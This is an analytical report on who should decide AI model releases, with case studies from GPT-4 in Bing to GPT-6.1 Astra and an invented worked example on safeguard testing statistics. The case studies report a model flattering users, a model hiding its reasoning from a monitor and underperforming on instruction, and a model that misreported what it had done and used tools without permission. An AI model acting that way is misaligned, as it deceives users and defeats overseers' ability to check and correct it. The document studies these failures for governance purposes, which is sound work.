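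This route works less well when the objection concerns the agency's leaders. In July 2025, more than 280 current and former NASA employees sent the interim administrator a formal dissent against rapid changes ordered by the White House. Flying reported that the administration dismissed their objections. An AI company should therefore allow objections to go past the chief executive to the board.

Anthropic has a reporting route that reaches its board, though for a narrower purpose. Under its noncompliance policy, staff can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously if they wish. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and update the board on reports every quarter. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it tells the board promptly. Anthropic says that since early 2026 employees have also been able to ask informally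 about a possible breach. This should help people who are unsure whether what they saw counts as one.

The scaling policy's reporting route has two gaps. It guarantees that a board member receives reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer, but not reports about the chief executive, and it covers only breaches of the policy. An evaluator who thinks a launch is reckless but can't point to a breach may therefore be unable to use it. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, noted in its analysis of an earlier version that this was not a complete whistleblowing policy, and that Anthropic deals with other misconduct separately.

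A company could close both gaps by letting anyone who objected at the meeting send the record and their objection directly to a named board member, without needing permission. If the risk is grave, the launch would wait up to two working days for the board member to let it proceed or refer it to the board committee. Some objectors would use this to delay launches they disliked, so each issue should get only one appeal unless new evidence appears.

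### What reopens a decision

Before the Challenger and Columbia accidents, engineers and managers gradually came to accept damage that the original shuttle design did not allow. Each safe return seemed to show that the shuttle could tolerate eroded O-rings or foam strikes. The Columbia investigators compared the engineers' experience base to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger and larger deviations.

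An AI company could easily make the same mistake. If an attacker gets past a filter but does no damage, the product team may conclude that the other safeguards are sufficient. The filter's failure should reopen the go/no-go decision even if no one was harmed. The head of evaluation should decide whether an event requires reopening it, just as the Columbia investigators wanted the independent authority to decide what counted as an anomaly.

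| Event | Example | Immediate step | Needed before the model returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| New capability | Users find that the model can break into networks it failed to enter in tests | Restrict the capability or withdraw the model | New tests and a new risk acceptance |
| Failed safeguard | A published trick defeats the main filter | Cut off the affected use | A repair, and a retest by someone who did not make it |
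| Incident | The model helps an attacker get into a hospital's systems | Withdraw the model and save the logs | An investigation and a new risk acceptance |
| Changed use | A model approved for security firms goes into a children's app | Stop the new use | A separate decision on that use |
| Expiry | The acceptance ends on 31 March | End access on that date | A fresh review |

These automatic triggers are stricter than Anthropic's approach, under which a weakened safeguard doesn't automatically void the earlier decision. If the company departs from the safeguards described in a Risk Report, it commits to tracking notable changes and reporting them, generally in a later report. It also says it should try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

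The engineer on call, the head of evaluation, the head of safety and the chief executive should each be able to withdraw a model immediately, without anyone else's approval. None of them should need proof that the danger is real, and the company shouldn't punish a false alarm raised in good faith. Withdrawal can hurt customers who rely on the model, so engineers should prepare smaller steps in advance, such as switching off one tool or going back to an earlier version.

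Returning a model to service should be harder than withdrawing it. The person who accepted the original risk, or someone more senior, must approve the return, and the head of evaluation must first agree that the new tests are adequate. The product manager can request the return but cannot approve it. If an alarm turns out to be false, the same people can approve the return within hours, using a one-page addition to the original record. After a second reopening for the same fault, someone one level higher should decide, because whoever approved the first repair now has a reason to defend it.

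## Five releases that tested who decides

Written rules have little effect if people ignore them when a launch is due, so this section compares how five releases between 2022 and 2026 were decided with a sound assignment of roles. There is enough public evidence to do this for at least part of each decision. The companies published a lot about their tests, especially in the later cases, but they usually wrote "we" where a decision record would give a person's name.

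### GPT-4 in Bing, India, 2022

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft says the two companies agreed on levels of ability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. It lists GPT-4 among the models reviewed.

Before OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft tested it on Bing users in India. In 2024, reports appeared that the test had gone ahead without the safety board's approval. The Indian newspaper Madhyamam, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft proceeded anyway. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests involved GPT-4, then confirmed it after the investigation was published.

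The exact dates of the tests are uncertain. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* places public tests of a chatbot called "Sidney" in November 2022 and reports some of the faults that later made headlines. In 2023 Semafor quoted a Microsoft statement that the company had begun testing chat in India in late 2020, using earlier models. A team that had run such tests for two years might have seen GPT-4 as another upgrade to an existing experiment. That is a guess, but it would explain how a model could be released without anyone calling it a release.

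OpenAI's directors were poorly informed too. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one. Madhyamam reports that another director, Tasha McCauley, heard about the Indian test informally, after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. The newspaper also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time, although someone at the company had apparently advised against it, so it is unclear when Altman learned of it.

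Microsoft launched the chatbot more widely in February 2023 and soon limited conversations to five turns because it behaved erratically in long ones. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the skipped review was "kind of completely ignored". The skipped review added to the directors' distrust of Altman. They dismissed him in November 2023, and he returned within days. These accounts attribute the decision to run the test to Microsoft, without naming a person.

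The matrix should have had a row for any use of an unreleased model by outsiders, however few they were.

| Task | Microsoft product lead | OpenAI's head of evaluation | Chair of the joint safety board | Directors of both companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let anyone outside the two companies use an unreleased model | R | C | A | I |

A RACI chart inside OpenAI could not have bound Microsoft, so the contract between the two companies had to make the chair's approval binding. The engineers could also have configured Bing's servers to block real users' questions from reaching a new model without a valid approval number, so that nobody could skip the board by accident.

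Product teams can object that companies learn about a model through small tests, and that a full board review of each one would discourage testing. To avoid that, the chair could approve a modest test in a day from a short file. Microsoft could still run its experiment, but with the approval of someone who wasn't waiting for the results.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began updating GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

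OpenAI published two accounts. In the first, released that week, it blamed too much attention to short-term user feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company decided to launch.

The model did well in most automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, whose job was to talk to each new model at length, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

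The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the model, and it thinks this weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The trial then relied partly on the same kind of ratings. Many people like being agreed with, so flattery could raise the model's score in the trial.

A small trial, like the first stage of a staged release, can also miss rare harms. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a serious harm to one user in 10,000 would have affected about 50,000 people.

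OpenAI considered holding back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI wrote that "we" made the decision. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes two employees on the causes. Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback, and model designer Aidan McLaughlin said the original standing instructions had unintended effects. Neither statement identifies who approved the launch.

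OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Its safety tests could already block a release, but most of them concerned malicious users. The company had used tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Under the new rules:

- Someone must explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch.
- Deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial went well.
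- Sycophancy tests become part of the launch process.
- Some models go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations.

The first two changes give weight to the testers' doubts. But OpenAI didn't specify who must approve the behaviour, so the new row in its matrix still had no one marked as accountable.

The expert testers should have been responsible (R) for judging the model's behaviour, and Jang, as head of model behaviour, should have been accountable (A) for approving it. The product manager should have been consulted (C). The launch decision would then have had to wait for Jang's approval.

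A vague feeling is arguably not enough to stop a launch. Testers who examine every model closely will nearly always dislike something, and a company that waited until everyone was content would rarely release anything. A doubt should therefore lead to a short hold and a specific test. The testers could probably have collected their 20 most worrying conversations and rerun them on the old model in two days. If the new model had flattered people much more often, they would have had a number to support their doubt, which neither they nor Boisjoly, on the night before the Challenger launch, had.

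The withdrawal went much better. OpenAI noticed the problem within two days and acted before it fully understood the causes. It could do this because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers.

### Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026

Anthropic faced its first serious decision about Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before it announced the model, when it had to decide whether staff could use it on the company's own systems. Early signs in training had suggested very strong abilities. In the system card, its published report on the model's tests, Anthropic describes a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage those systems, the first such review it had held. The model passed, and an early version became available for internal use on 24 February.

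A day is a short time to examine a new kind of model. According to the system card, early internal versions took problematic actions, and internal use exposed problems in Anthropic's safety processes. Late in the evaluation, staff found oversights that could have made the model look less capable than it was and made its written reasoning look like a more reliable guide to its behaviour than it was. The card does not name who approved internal use.

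The tests also showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic let outside groups, including government organisations, test the model for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. On 7 April it announced that it would release the model only to selected organisations, which would use it to find and fix software weaknesses in a programme called Project Glasswing.

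Two separate decisions led to this. Anthropic's experts wrote an analysis of how the model changed the company's latest Risk Report, and colleagues commented on it. The Responsible Scaling Officer then made "the ultimate determination" on that analysis and was therefore accountable (A) for the assessment. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify who makes this determination for analyses between reports.

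The most important decision about the model, to limit its release, is harder to attribute to a role. Anthropic writes that "we decided" on it and notes in a footnote that the company's scaling policy, which assigns the roles, did not require it. The company considered the catastrophic risks covered by that policy to be low. It held the model back because of the model's hacking ability, which the system card treats separately.

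Anthropic deserves credit for being more careful than its rules required. But a company can easily drop a voluntary limit unless there is a record of who may lift it and what evidence they need. The written risk assessment also gave outsiders little influence over the decision. When Anthropic published its update on the risk of misaligned behaviour, an internal team had already seen the redacted passages, but some outside reviewers were still due to receive them.

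Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a new model of the same class in two forms, according to its system card. Claude Fable 5 was released to the public for general use, with additional safeguards that blocked tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing. Anthropic again presents the release as its own decision ("we are releasing it").

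Fable 5 reached the public with extra safeguards, so the June decision concerned a different model with a different residual risk. The sequence therefore doesn't show that the April limit was mistaken. It does show why a matrix needs a separate row for each group of users rather than a single row for "release Mythos".

| Who gets the model | Accountable | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | A senior executive outside the team that trained it | A review of its behaviour, and a tested way to switch it off |
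| Selected partners | Chief executive | Tests of its dangerous abilities, and a check on each partner |
| The public, with safeguards | Chief executive, once the board committee has consented | Attacks on the safeguards by people who did not build them |
| Partners, with safeguards lifted | Chief executive | A reason why each partner needs the extra abilities |

The date access begins also matters. Some launch partners had apparently used Mythos Preview before the 7 April announcement, since they supplied testimonials for it. If "release" means the announcement, no row of the matrix covers their earlier access, and nobody has to sign for it.

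### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI handled its doubts about Astra better than its doubts about GPT-4o. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. Without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous, OpenAI restricted its access to networks and tools, monitored every run in which it acted as an agent, and halted Astra work that did not meet the new controls.

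The two-week pause after the Hugging Face attack also covered some of Astra's training. According to Axios, a significant number of Astra and hacking-related research projects were still on hold on 18 August until they could meet the tougher security standard. OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra was Critical and its safeguards were sufficient, and released it two days later.

The evidence for the Critical rating came mainly from OpenAI's own experts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), they gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and no hints, and it had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

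Irregular, an outside tester, reported less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI adopted the more alarming conclusion. That was sensible, because wrongly rating a model Critical only makes the company add extra safeguards, while rating it too low leaves everyone else exposed.

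The evidence on the safeguards was mixed. Without any filters, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59% for its predecessor. Four private firms tried to defeat the safeguards, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI found further methods in its own search and then addressed them. In OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face attack, the previous model went after planted targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

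But Astra had become better at hiding its reasoning. When testers told it to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to conceal this, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model. According to the system card, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably" if a model did this on its own initiative. The UK's AI Security Institute also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but had too little time for in-depth analysis and could not complete its tests of the model as an agent.

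This result affects how much every other test can be trusted, because low scores on a test of dangerous abilities are reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI's testers had to instruct Astra to underperform, so the result is evidence that it can do so, but not that it tends to. Somebody still had to decide whether the remaining tests were good enough to rely on.

Few details of the Safety Advisory Group's role are public. The 1 September post doesn't mention the group. The system card, published two days later, states that an internal Safeguards Report informed "our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

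The group was therefore consulted, but that passage leaves out what the group recommended, whether it attached conditions, whether any member disagreed, and whether the chief executive or a designee decided. The determination covers only one of the four questions in a release matrix, whether the safeguards suffice. Whoever accepted the risk from a model that can hide its reasoning should have signed for that risk separately.

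Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reports that the release was initially limited to businesses. OpenAI at first gave access for advanced security work to only a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 92% of requests to write a program demonstrating an attack with this access, compared with 2.4% without it. An attacker who got hold of a Daybreak Blue account could therefore get far more help than an ordinary user, so each extension of the programme needs its own decision.

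OpenAI kept changing the system card after the launch. On 9 September it expanded its description of the limitations of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Publishing a dated list of changes is good practice, but the decision record should show whether the leaders had read that caution by 3 September. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Running agents continuously with little supervision is a changed use that the original approval should not cover.

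The matrix for Astra should have contained these rows.

| Decision | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the model as Critical | OpenAI's experts, with outside testers | Chair of the Safety Advisory Group |
| Judge whether the tests can be trusted if the model can underperform on purpose | A reviewer who did not design them | Head of evaluation |
| Accept the remaining risk | The risk owner for hacking, who drafts the statement | Chief executive, by name |
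| Extend Daybreak Blue to more organisations | The programme's manager | A senior executive outside the product team |
| Use Astra in always-on agents | The agents' product manager | Chief executive, after a new assessment |

The group's recommendation should be attached verbatim to the third row so that readers can see whether the chief executive followed it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing long tasks without help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on Monday 28 September that it would not release the model. OpenAI's annual developer conference was a day away, according to *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (Deccan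 Chronicle, 2026).

Researchers who tested the model inside the company raised the concerns. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, Wall Street Journal), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described two ways the model was worse than its predecessor. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

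The two faults make each other worse. A person can often repair the damage if an agent exceeds its instructions and discloses it, but if the agent reports that it stayed within them, nobody knows there is damage to repair.

The researchers who raised the concerns supplied the evidence, so they were Responsible (R). Jain explained the decision in public, but this doesn't show that she made it. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Zeff and Stanciuc, 2026) describes the cancellation as OpenAI's, and OpenAI's framework reserves launch decisions for the chief executive or a designee. If Jain was that designee, she was Accountable (A). If not, either she was Consulted (C) and the decision-maker followed her advice, or she had a power to stop launches that the framework does not mention.

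It is also unclear which rule the model broke. The launch rules of May 2025 fit better than the framework, because they made deception a reason to block a release, while the framework covers three kinds of ability that don't include honesty towards users. In April 2025, OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts about a model because users liked it. In September 2026, it cancelled a more capable model over its behaviour. This is what one would expect if the new rules worked, but it doesn't prove that the testers have gained power, because the 2026 model had failed tests, which was stronger evidence than the doubts raised in 2025.

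OpenAI said it would focus on making future models safer, and expected them to be more capable too. It later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was available by mid-November. The decision record for that model should include the two tests its predecessor failed, with the same pass marks, so that a company can't end a dispute over a failed model by giving it a new version number.

The matrix should also have specified what the refusal covered. Declining to put a model into ChatGPT does not stop employees from using it to write code, where an agent that oversteps its instructions and hides having done so could do serious damage. A decision not to release a model should state whether internal use continues, and a separate person should be accountable for that choice. The chief executive should be accountable (A) for the refusal, and the researchers should see the written reasons.

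### Four patterns and the signs an auditor would look for

The cases contain four patterns, and most of the signs appear in records that a company already keeps.

| Pattern | Clearest case | Sign in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Approver bypassed | GPT-4 in Bing | Outside users reached the model before the approval date, or no approval covers that group |
| Doubt without standing | GPT-4o | Testers' notes contain a concern, but the decision record has no dissent, no reply and no extra test |
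| Decision made before public release | Claude Mythos Preview | Staff or partners depended on the model before anyone signed for the risk |
| Late stop | GPT-6.1 Astra | The decisive test took place just before launch, or weeks passed between the first failure and the stop |

To find a bypassed approver, an auditor should start from the server logs rather than the file of approvals, because the file lists only the releases for which somebody asked permission. The logs record which model answered which users, including the 1% of traffic that a team diverted for an experiment. Whenever a model first answers a new group of users, there should be an approval for that group. Microsoft's statement that the safety board had reviewed GPT-4 may well be true of a later release. If so, an auditor who searched only for the model's name would have found that approval and stopped looking.

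Doubts are harder to trace because people often express them in chat messages. An auditor could collect the concerns that testers raised before recent launches and check what each one led to, such as a new test, a delay or a written answer. Suppose testers recorded doubts before 30 launches, and all 30 went ahead on the planned day. If the doubts had even a 10% chance of delaying each launch, the chance of all 30 being on time would be about 4% (0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.04). The doubts might all have been trivial, but the auditor should read a few of them before concluding that.

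To check whether a release was decided too early, reviewers can compare the date the risk was accepted with the dates of events that made the release harder to refuse, such as the start of wide internal use, signed contracts, partners' testimonials and a reserved conference slot. If most of those events came first, the final meeting probably confirmed a decision that others had already made. Early use is acceptable if someone signs off on each step as it grows, and it can be helpful. Anthropic discovered some of its own mistakes because staff were using Mythos Preview.

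An auditor should judge a late stop more gently, because stopping late is much better than releasing a bad model. The auditor should ask when the decisive test could first have been run. If a version of GPT-6.1 Astra from a month earlier would have failed the same honesty test, the test belongs a month earlier in the schedule, when fewer people are counting on the launch. With GPT-4o, the stop came after the release because no test for sycophancy existed. The auditor should report the delay but not count the stop against the people who ordered it, or the next team that finds a fault two days before a launch will have a reason to keep quiet.

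## A complete matrix for one release, worked through

This example is invented. Northmere, a developer with 250 employees, wants to release Wren 3, a model that writes and runs programs for business customers through an online service. The company mainly worries that an attacker could use Wren 3 to break into a firm's network, encrypt its files and demand a ransom.

### The matrix

Each row begins with a verb, and people outside the company can have a column, as Smith and Erwin's *Role & Responsibility Charting* advises. The internal evaluator column covers two people: a lead evaluator, who designs and runs the tests, and a head of evaluation, who reports directly to the chief executive.

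| Decision or task | ML engineer | Product manager | Internal evaluator | Outside evaluator | Safety head | Chief executive | Board committee | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set acceptance criteria | C | C | R (head) | C | R | C | A | I |
| Approve internal deployment | R | C | C | | A | I | I | |
| Design tests | C | C | R, A (lead) | C | C | | | |
| Run tests | C | I | R, A (lead) | I | I | | | |
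| Judge test adequacy | C | I | A (head) | R | I | I | | |
| Build safeguards | R | A | C | | C | | | |
| Judge safeguards | C | C | R (lead) | C | A | I | I | |
| Accept residual risk | C | C | R (head) | C | R | A | I | I |
| Decide go/no-go | C | R | C | I | C | A | I | I |
| Withdraw the model | R | I | I | I | A | I | I | I |

Each A has a reason.

| Decision or task | Holder of the A | Reason |
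|---|---|---|
| Set acceptance criteria | Board committee | Its members have no launch target, so they gain little from a loose limit |
| Approve internal deployment | Safety head | She works outside the team that trained the model and can refuse |
| Design tests | Lead evaluator | She knows the danger best, and somebody must answer for a test that is missing |
| Run tests | Lead evaluator | She controls the test computers and the logs |
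| Judge test adequacy | Head of evaluation | He did not design the tests and has no launch target |
| Build safeguards | Product manager | He controls the engineers' time, and his launch depends on their work |
| Judge safeguards | Safety head | Her team did not build them |
| Accept residual risk | Chief executive | She controls the money and staff that could reduce the risk, and produced none of the evidence |
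| Decide go/no-go | Chief executive | She can weigh the risk against law, staffing and revenue for the whole company |
| Withdraw the model | Safety head | Somebody must answer if nobody acts, and a false alarm costs her little |

The last row has no C because consultation takes time. The engineer on call, the head of evaluation and the chief executive also have stop authority.

The chief executive is accountable (A) in two consecutive rows, which is the weakest part of the chart, so she signs the two decisions separately. For any harm that Northmere could not afford to pay for, the company adds an eleventh row that requires the board committee's consent.

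### A limit of 2% and how to read the interval

On 2 February, before any testing, the board committee approves the main criterion that at most 2% of attacks may get past the safeguards, judged by the upper end of the 95% interval. The committee also fixes the formula for the interval and allows one repeat, with at least 1,600 new attacks, if the first test fails.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends stating which attackers a requirement covers and what it assumes. Northmere's criterion covers people with an ordinary customer account and no help from inside the company. The 2% level has a parallel in British government guidance. For the most critical public services, CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026) sets a minimum of 98% correct refusals of unsafe or out-of-scope requests.

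In the first test, the lead evaluator runs 400 attacks on Wren, and 4 succeed. That rate is 1.0%, half the limit, but nobody can try every possible attack, and another sample of 400 would probably give a different count. The 95% interval, which is the range of true success rates that fit the sample reasonably well, runs from about 0.3% to 2.5%. Wren fails because the top of that range is above the 2% limit.

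The upper end comes from asking how high the true rate could be before a result this good became very unlikely. If 2.54% of all attacks worked, a test of 400 would find four or fewer successes only one time in 40, or 2.5% of the time. In symbols, the upper end is the value of p that solves

Σ (k = 0 to 4) C(400, k) × p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>400 − k</sup> = 0.025

where C(400, k) is the number of ways to choose k attacks out of 400. The lower end is the rate at which four or more successes would be equally unlikely. Leaving out 2.5% at each end gives the 95%.

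Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the 95% describes the method used to calculate the interval. If evaluators repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. People often misread the 95% as the probability that the true rate lies in the one interval they have.

The committee was right to fix the formula, because the choice changes the result. The textbook formula is

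observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / number of attacks)

| Test | Observed rate | Exact interval | Textbook interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 successes in 400 | 1.0% | 0.27% to 2.54% (fail) | 0.02% to 1.98% (pass) |
| 16 successes in 1,600 | 1.0% | 0.57% to 1.62% (pass) | 0.51% to 1.49% (pass) |

Wren would have passed the first test under the textbook formula, but that formula relies on an approximation that works badly for small samples. In simulated tests of 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that its "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Wren's sample of 400 is larger, but it contained only four successes, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) warns that the formula is also erratic when the rate is very high or very low.

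Northmere uses the exact (Clopper-Pearson) formula, which tends to give intervals that are slightly too wide. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson formula for that reason. For these two tests, both formulas give the same upper ends to two decimal places, so the choice doesn't matter here. Both are available in SciPy, a free software library, and an auditor can recompute the result in a few minutes.

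### What each role does after the first test

| Role | Next step |
|---|---|
| Lead evaluator | Reports the count, the interval and the transcripts of all four successful attacks |
| Outside evaluator | Checks that the test used the right version and counted the successes correctly, and finds no error |
| Head of evaluation | Keeps the result on file and orders the one permitted repeat |
| Safety head | Rules that the safeguards have not met the limit |
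| ML engineer | Prepares a fix for the four attacks but doesn't install it, because the repeat must test the same version |
| Product manager | Moves the launch date and tells the waiting customers |
| Chief executive | Records a hold |
| Board committee | Learns of the hold and leaves the limit at 2% |
| Internal audit | Needs to do nothing until the decision record is complete |

The product manager also asks whether Northmere could release Wren now and disclose the shortfall. Some guidance for companies could allow this. AWS's *Address unmet release criteria* recommends documenting the limitations and asking stakeholders to review whether the business objectives still support the release. That is reasonable for a criterion about speed or tone, but for a safety limit it would let people who want the launch reconsider the limit after seeing the result. Northmere therefore doesn't allow its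 chief executive to waive the safety limit.

A middle band, fixed in advance, would be a better way to add flexibility. US regulators did this for diabetes drugs in 2008, after concerns that one class of these drugs harmed the heart. *Saxagliptin for the treatment of type 2 diabetes mellitus* (Cobble and Frederich, 2012) describes how regulators looked at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk of heart attacks, strokes and related deaths, relative to other treatment. A drug needed an upper end below 1.8 to be considered for approval. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the maker also had to run a further safety trial after approval.

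Northmere's committee could have allowed a very small release, with more testing, if the upper end was between 2% and 3%. The first result would have qualified. This would be sensible if the company can switch the service off and repair the harm.

The failure is weak evidence that the safeguards are bad. With 400 attacks, Wren could pass only if two or fewer succeeded. Safeguards that let 1% of attacks succeed would pass that test only about 24% of the time. With 1,600 attacks, up to 21 can succeed, and the same safeguards would pass about 91% of the time. The first test was too small for the limit. The lead evaluator holds the A for the design, so she is accountable for that mistake, which she could have found by doing the same calculation before the test began.

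### The second test

In the repeat, 16 of 1,600 attacks succeed. The observed rate is again 1.0%, but the interval now runs from about 0.6% to 1.6%, and Wren passes. If the true rate were 2%, 16 or fewer successes would occur about one time in 800.

Repeating a failed test is risky because a company that repeats it often enough will eventually pass. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, calls this "testing into compliance". Suppose Wren's true rate were exactly 2%. A single test of 400 attacks would wrongly pass it 1.3% of the time, but at least one of 20 such tests would pass it 23% of the time. Because the attacks are automated, a team could run 20 tests in an afternoon. Northmere allows only one repeat, which must be larger, and this keeps the chance of a wrong pass below 4%.

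The FDA guidance recommends setting the maximum number of retests in advance and, in many cases, having a second, equally qualified analyst do them. If the laboratory finds no error in the first test, it has no scientific basis for discarding the failed result, and the unit that decides on release must consider every result. Northmere follows the same rules, so a colleague of the lead evaluator runs the repeat, and both results go into the record.

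The FDA guidance advises against averaging a failure with later passes because this can hide large differences between the tests. Wren's two tests found the same rate. Combining them as an extra check gives 20 successes in 2,000 attacks, with an upper end of about 1.5%, so leaving out the first test did not change the outcome.

The outside evaluator's most important job is to check that the 1,600 attacks are new. If the evaluators had reworded each of the original 400 attacks in four ways, the four that worked would probably have worked in all four versions. That would also have produced 16 successes in 1,600 and a much narrower interval, but the evaluators would have learned almost nothing. The formula assumes that the attacks are independent, and its result doesn't show whether they are.

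The interval also applies only to attacks like those in the sample. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Northmere's evaluators wrote all their attacks in English, so the result is weak evidence about attacks in Russian or Portuguese. The head of evaluation approves the tests as adequate only for attacks in English.

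The engineers then block the 20 attacks that worked, and the evaluators rerun all 2,000 on the repaired version. None succeeds, which shows that the repair works and hasn't weakened the filter against the other 1,980. This result doesn't lower the estimated rate, because the engineers built the repair from the 20 attacks it now blocks.

### From a success rate to a residual risk

A rate of 1% per attack isn't the risk that someone will suffer a break-in, since a determined intruder will try more than once. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes feeding the results of such tests into a model of how far the safeguards hold back real attackers. The safety head uses a very simple version for a first stage of 500 business customers over 90 days:

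- Intruders get hold of 5 customer accounts. This is a guess.
- Each intruder makes 20 attempts before the monitoring system closes the account. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%.
- One in 100 of the intruders who succeed goes on to a break-in that would not have happened without Wren. This is also a guess.

The estimated risk is 5 × 0.18 × 0.01, or about 0.9%. If the success rate is at the upper end of its interval, 1.62% per attack, the risk rises to about 1.4%. But if one successful intruder in 10 went on to a break-in, instead of one in 100, the risk would be about 9%. The tests have made the success rate the best-known number in the calculation, so much more of the uncertainty now comes from the numbers that were guessed.

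| Part | Statement of residual risk |
|---|---|
| Harm | An intruder uses Wren to break into a firm's network and encrypt its files |
| Severity | About $5 million in losses; no deaths expected |
| Likelihood after safeguards | About 0.9% in 90 days, with 500 customers |
| Uncertainty | From 0.1% to 10%, mainly because of the two guesses |
| Who bears it | The firm and its own customers; Northmere's insurance covers claims of up to $10 million |

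The head of evaluation rates the likelihood and the safety head drafts the rest. The chief executive can accept this risk for the company because Northmere could pay for the harm, so the eleventh row doesn't apply.

At the meeting on 23 March, an ML engineer objects that the monitoring system counts attempts separately for each account, so an intruder with three accounts could make 60 attempts. If all five intruders could make 60 attempts, each intruder's chance of success would rise to 45%, and the overall risk to about 2.3%. The chief executive agrees that the estimate is too low. She accepts the higher risk for 90 days and adds the condition that the engineers fix the monitoring.

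### The decision record

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Wren 3.0.1 with filter version 12 and account monitoring, for 500 business customers from 25 March; no public sign-up |
| Criteria and results | At most 2% of attacks succeed, on the upper end of the exact 95% interval. First test: 4 of 400, upper end 2.54%, fail. Second test: 16 of 1,600, upper end 1.62%, pass by 0.38 percentage points |
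| Exceptions | None. Northmere has used its one permitted repeat |
| Evidence | Both test reports, all 2,000 transcripts, the rerun after the repair and the outside evaluator's review. Missing: attacks in other languages. The chief executive received the file on 16 March |
| Residual risk | About 2.3% in 90 days, after the engineer's correction, of a $5 million break-in. Helen Marsh accepted it in a separate statement on 23 March |
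| Advice | Head of evaluation: tests adequate for English. Safety head: safeguards sufficient for this group. Product manager: release, as he had also advised after the first test |
| Dissent | ML engineer: "An intruder with several accounts gets far more than 20 attempts." Reply: correct; see the new estimate and the second condition |
| Outcome and reasons | Staged release. Wren finds faults in customers' software that they would otherwise miss, and Northmere can cut off access within five minutes |
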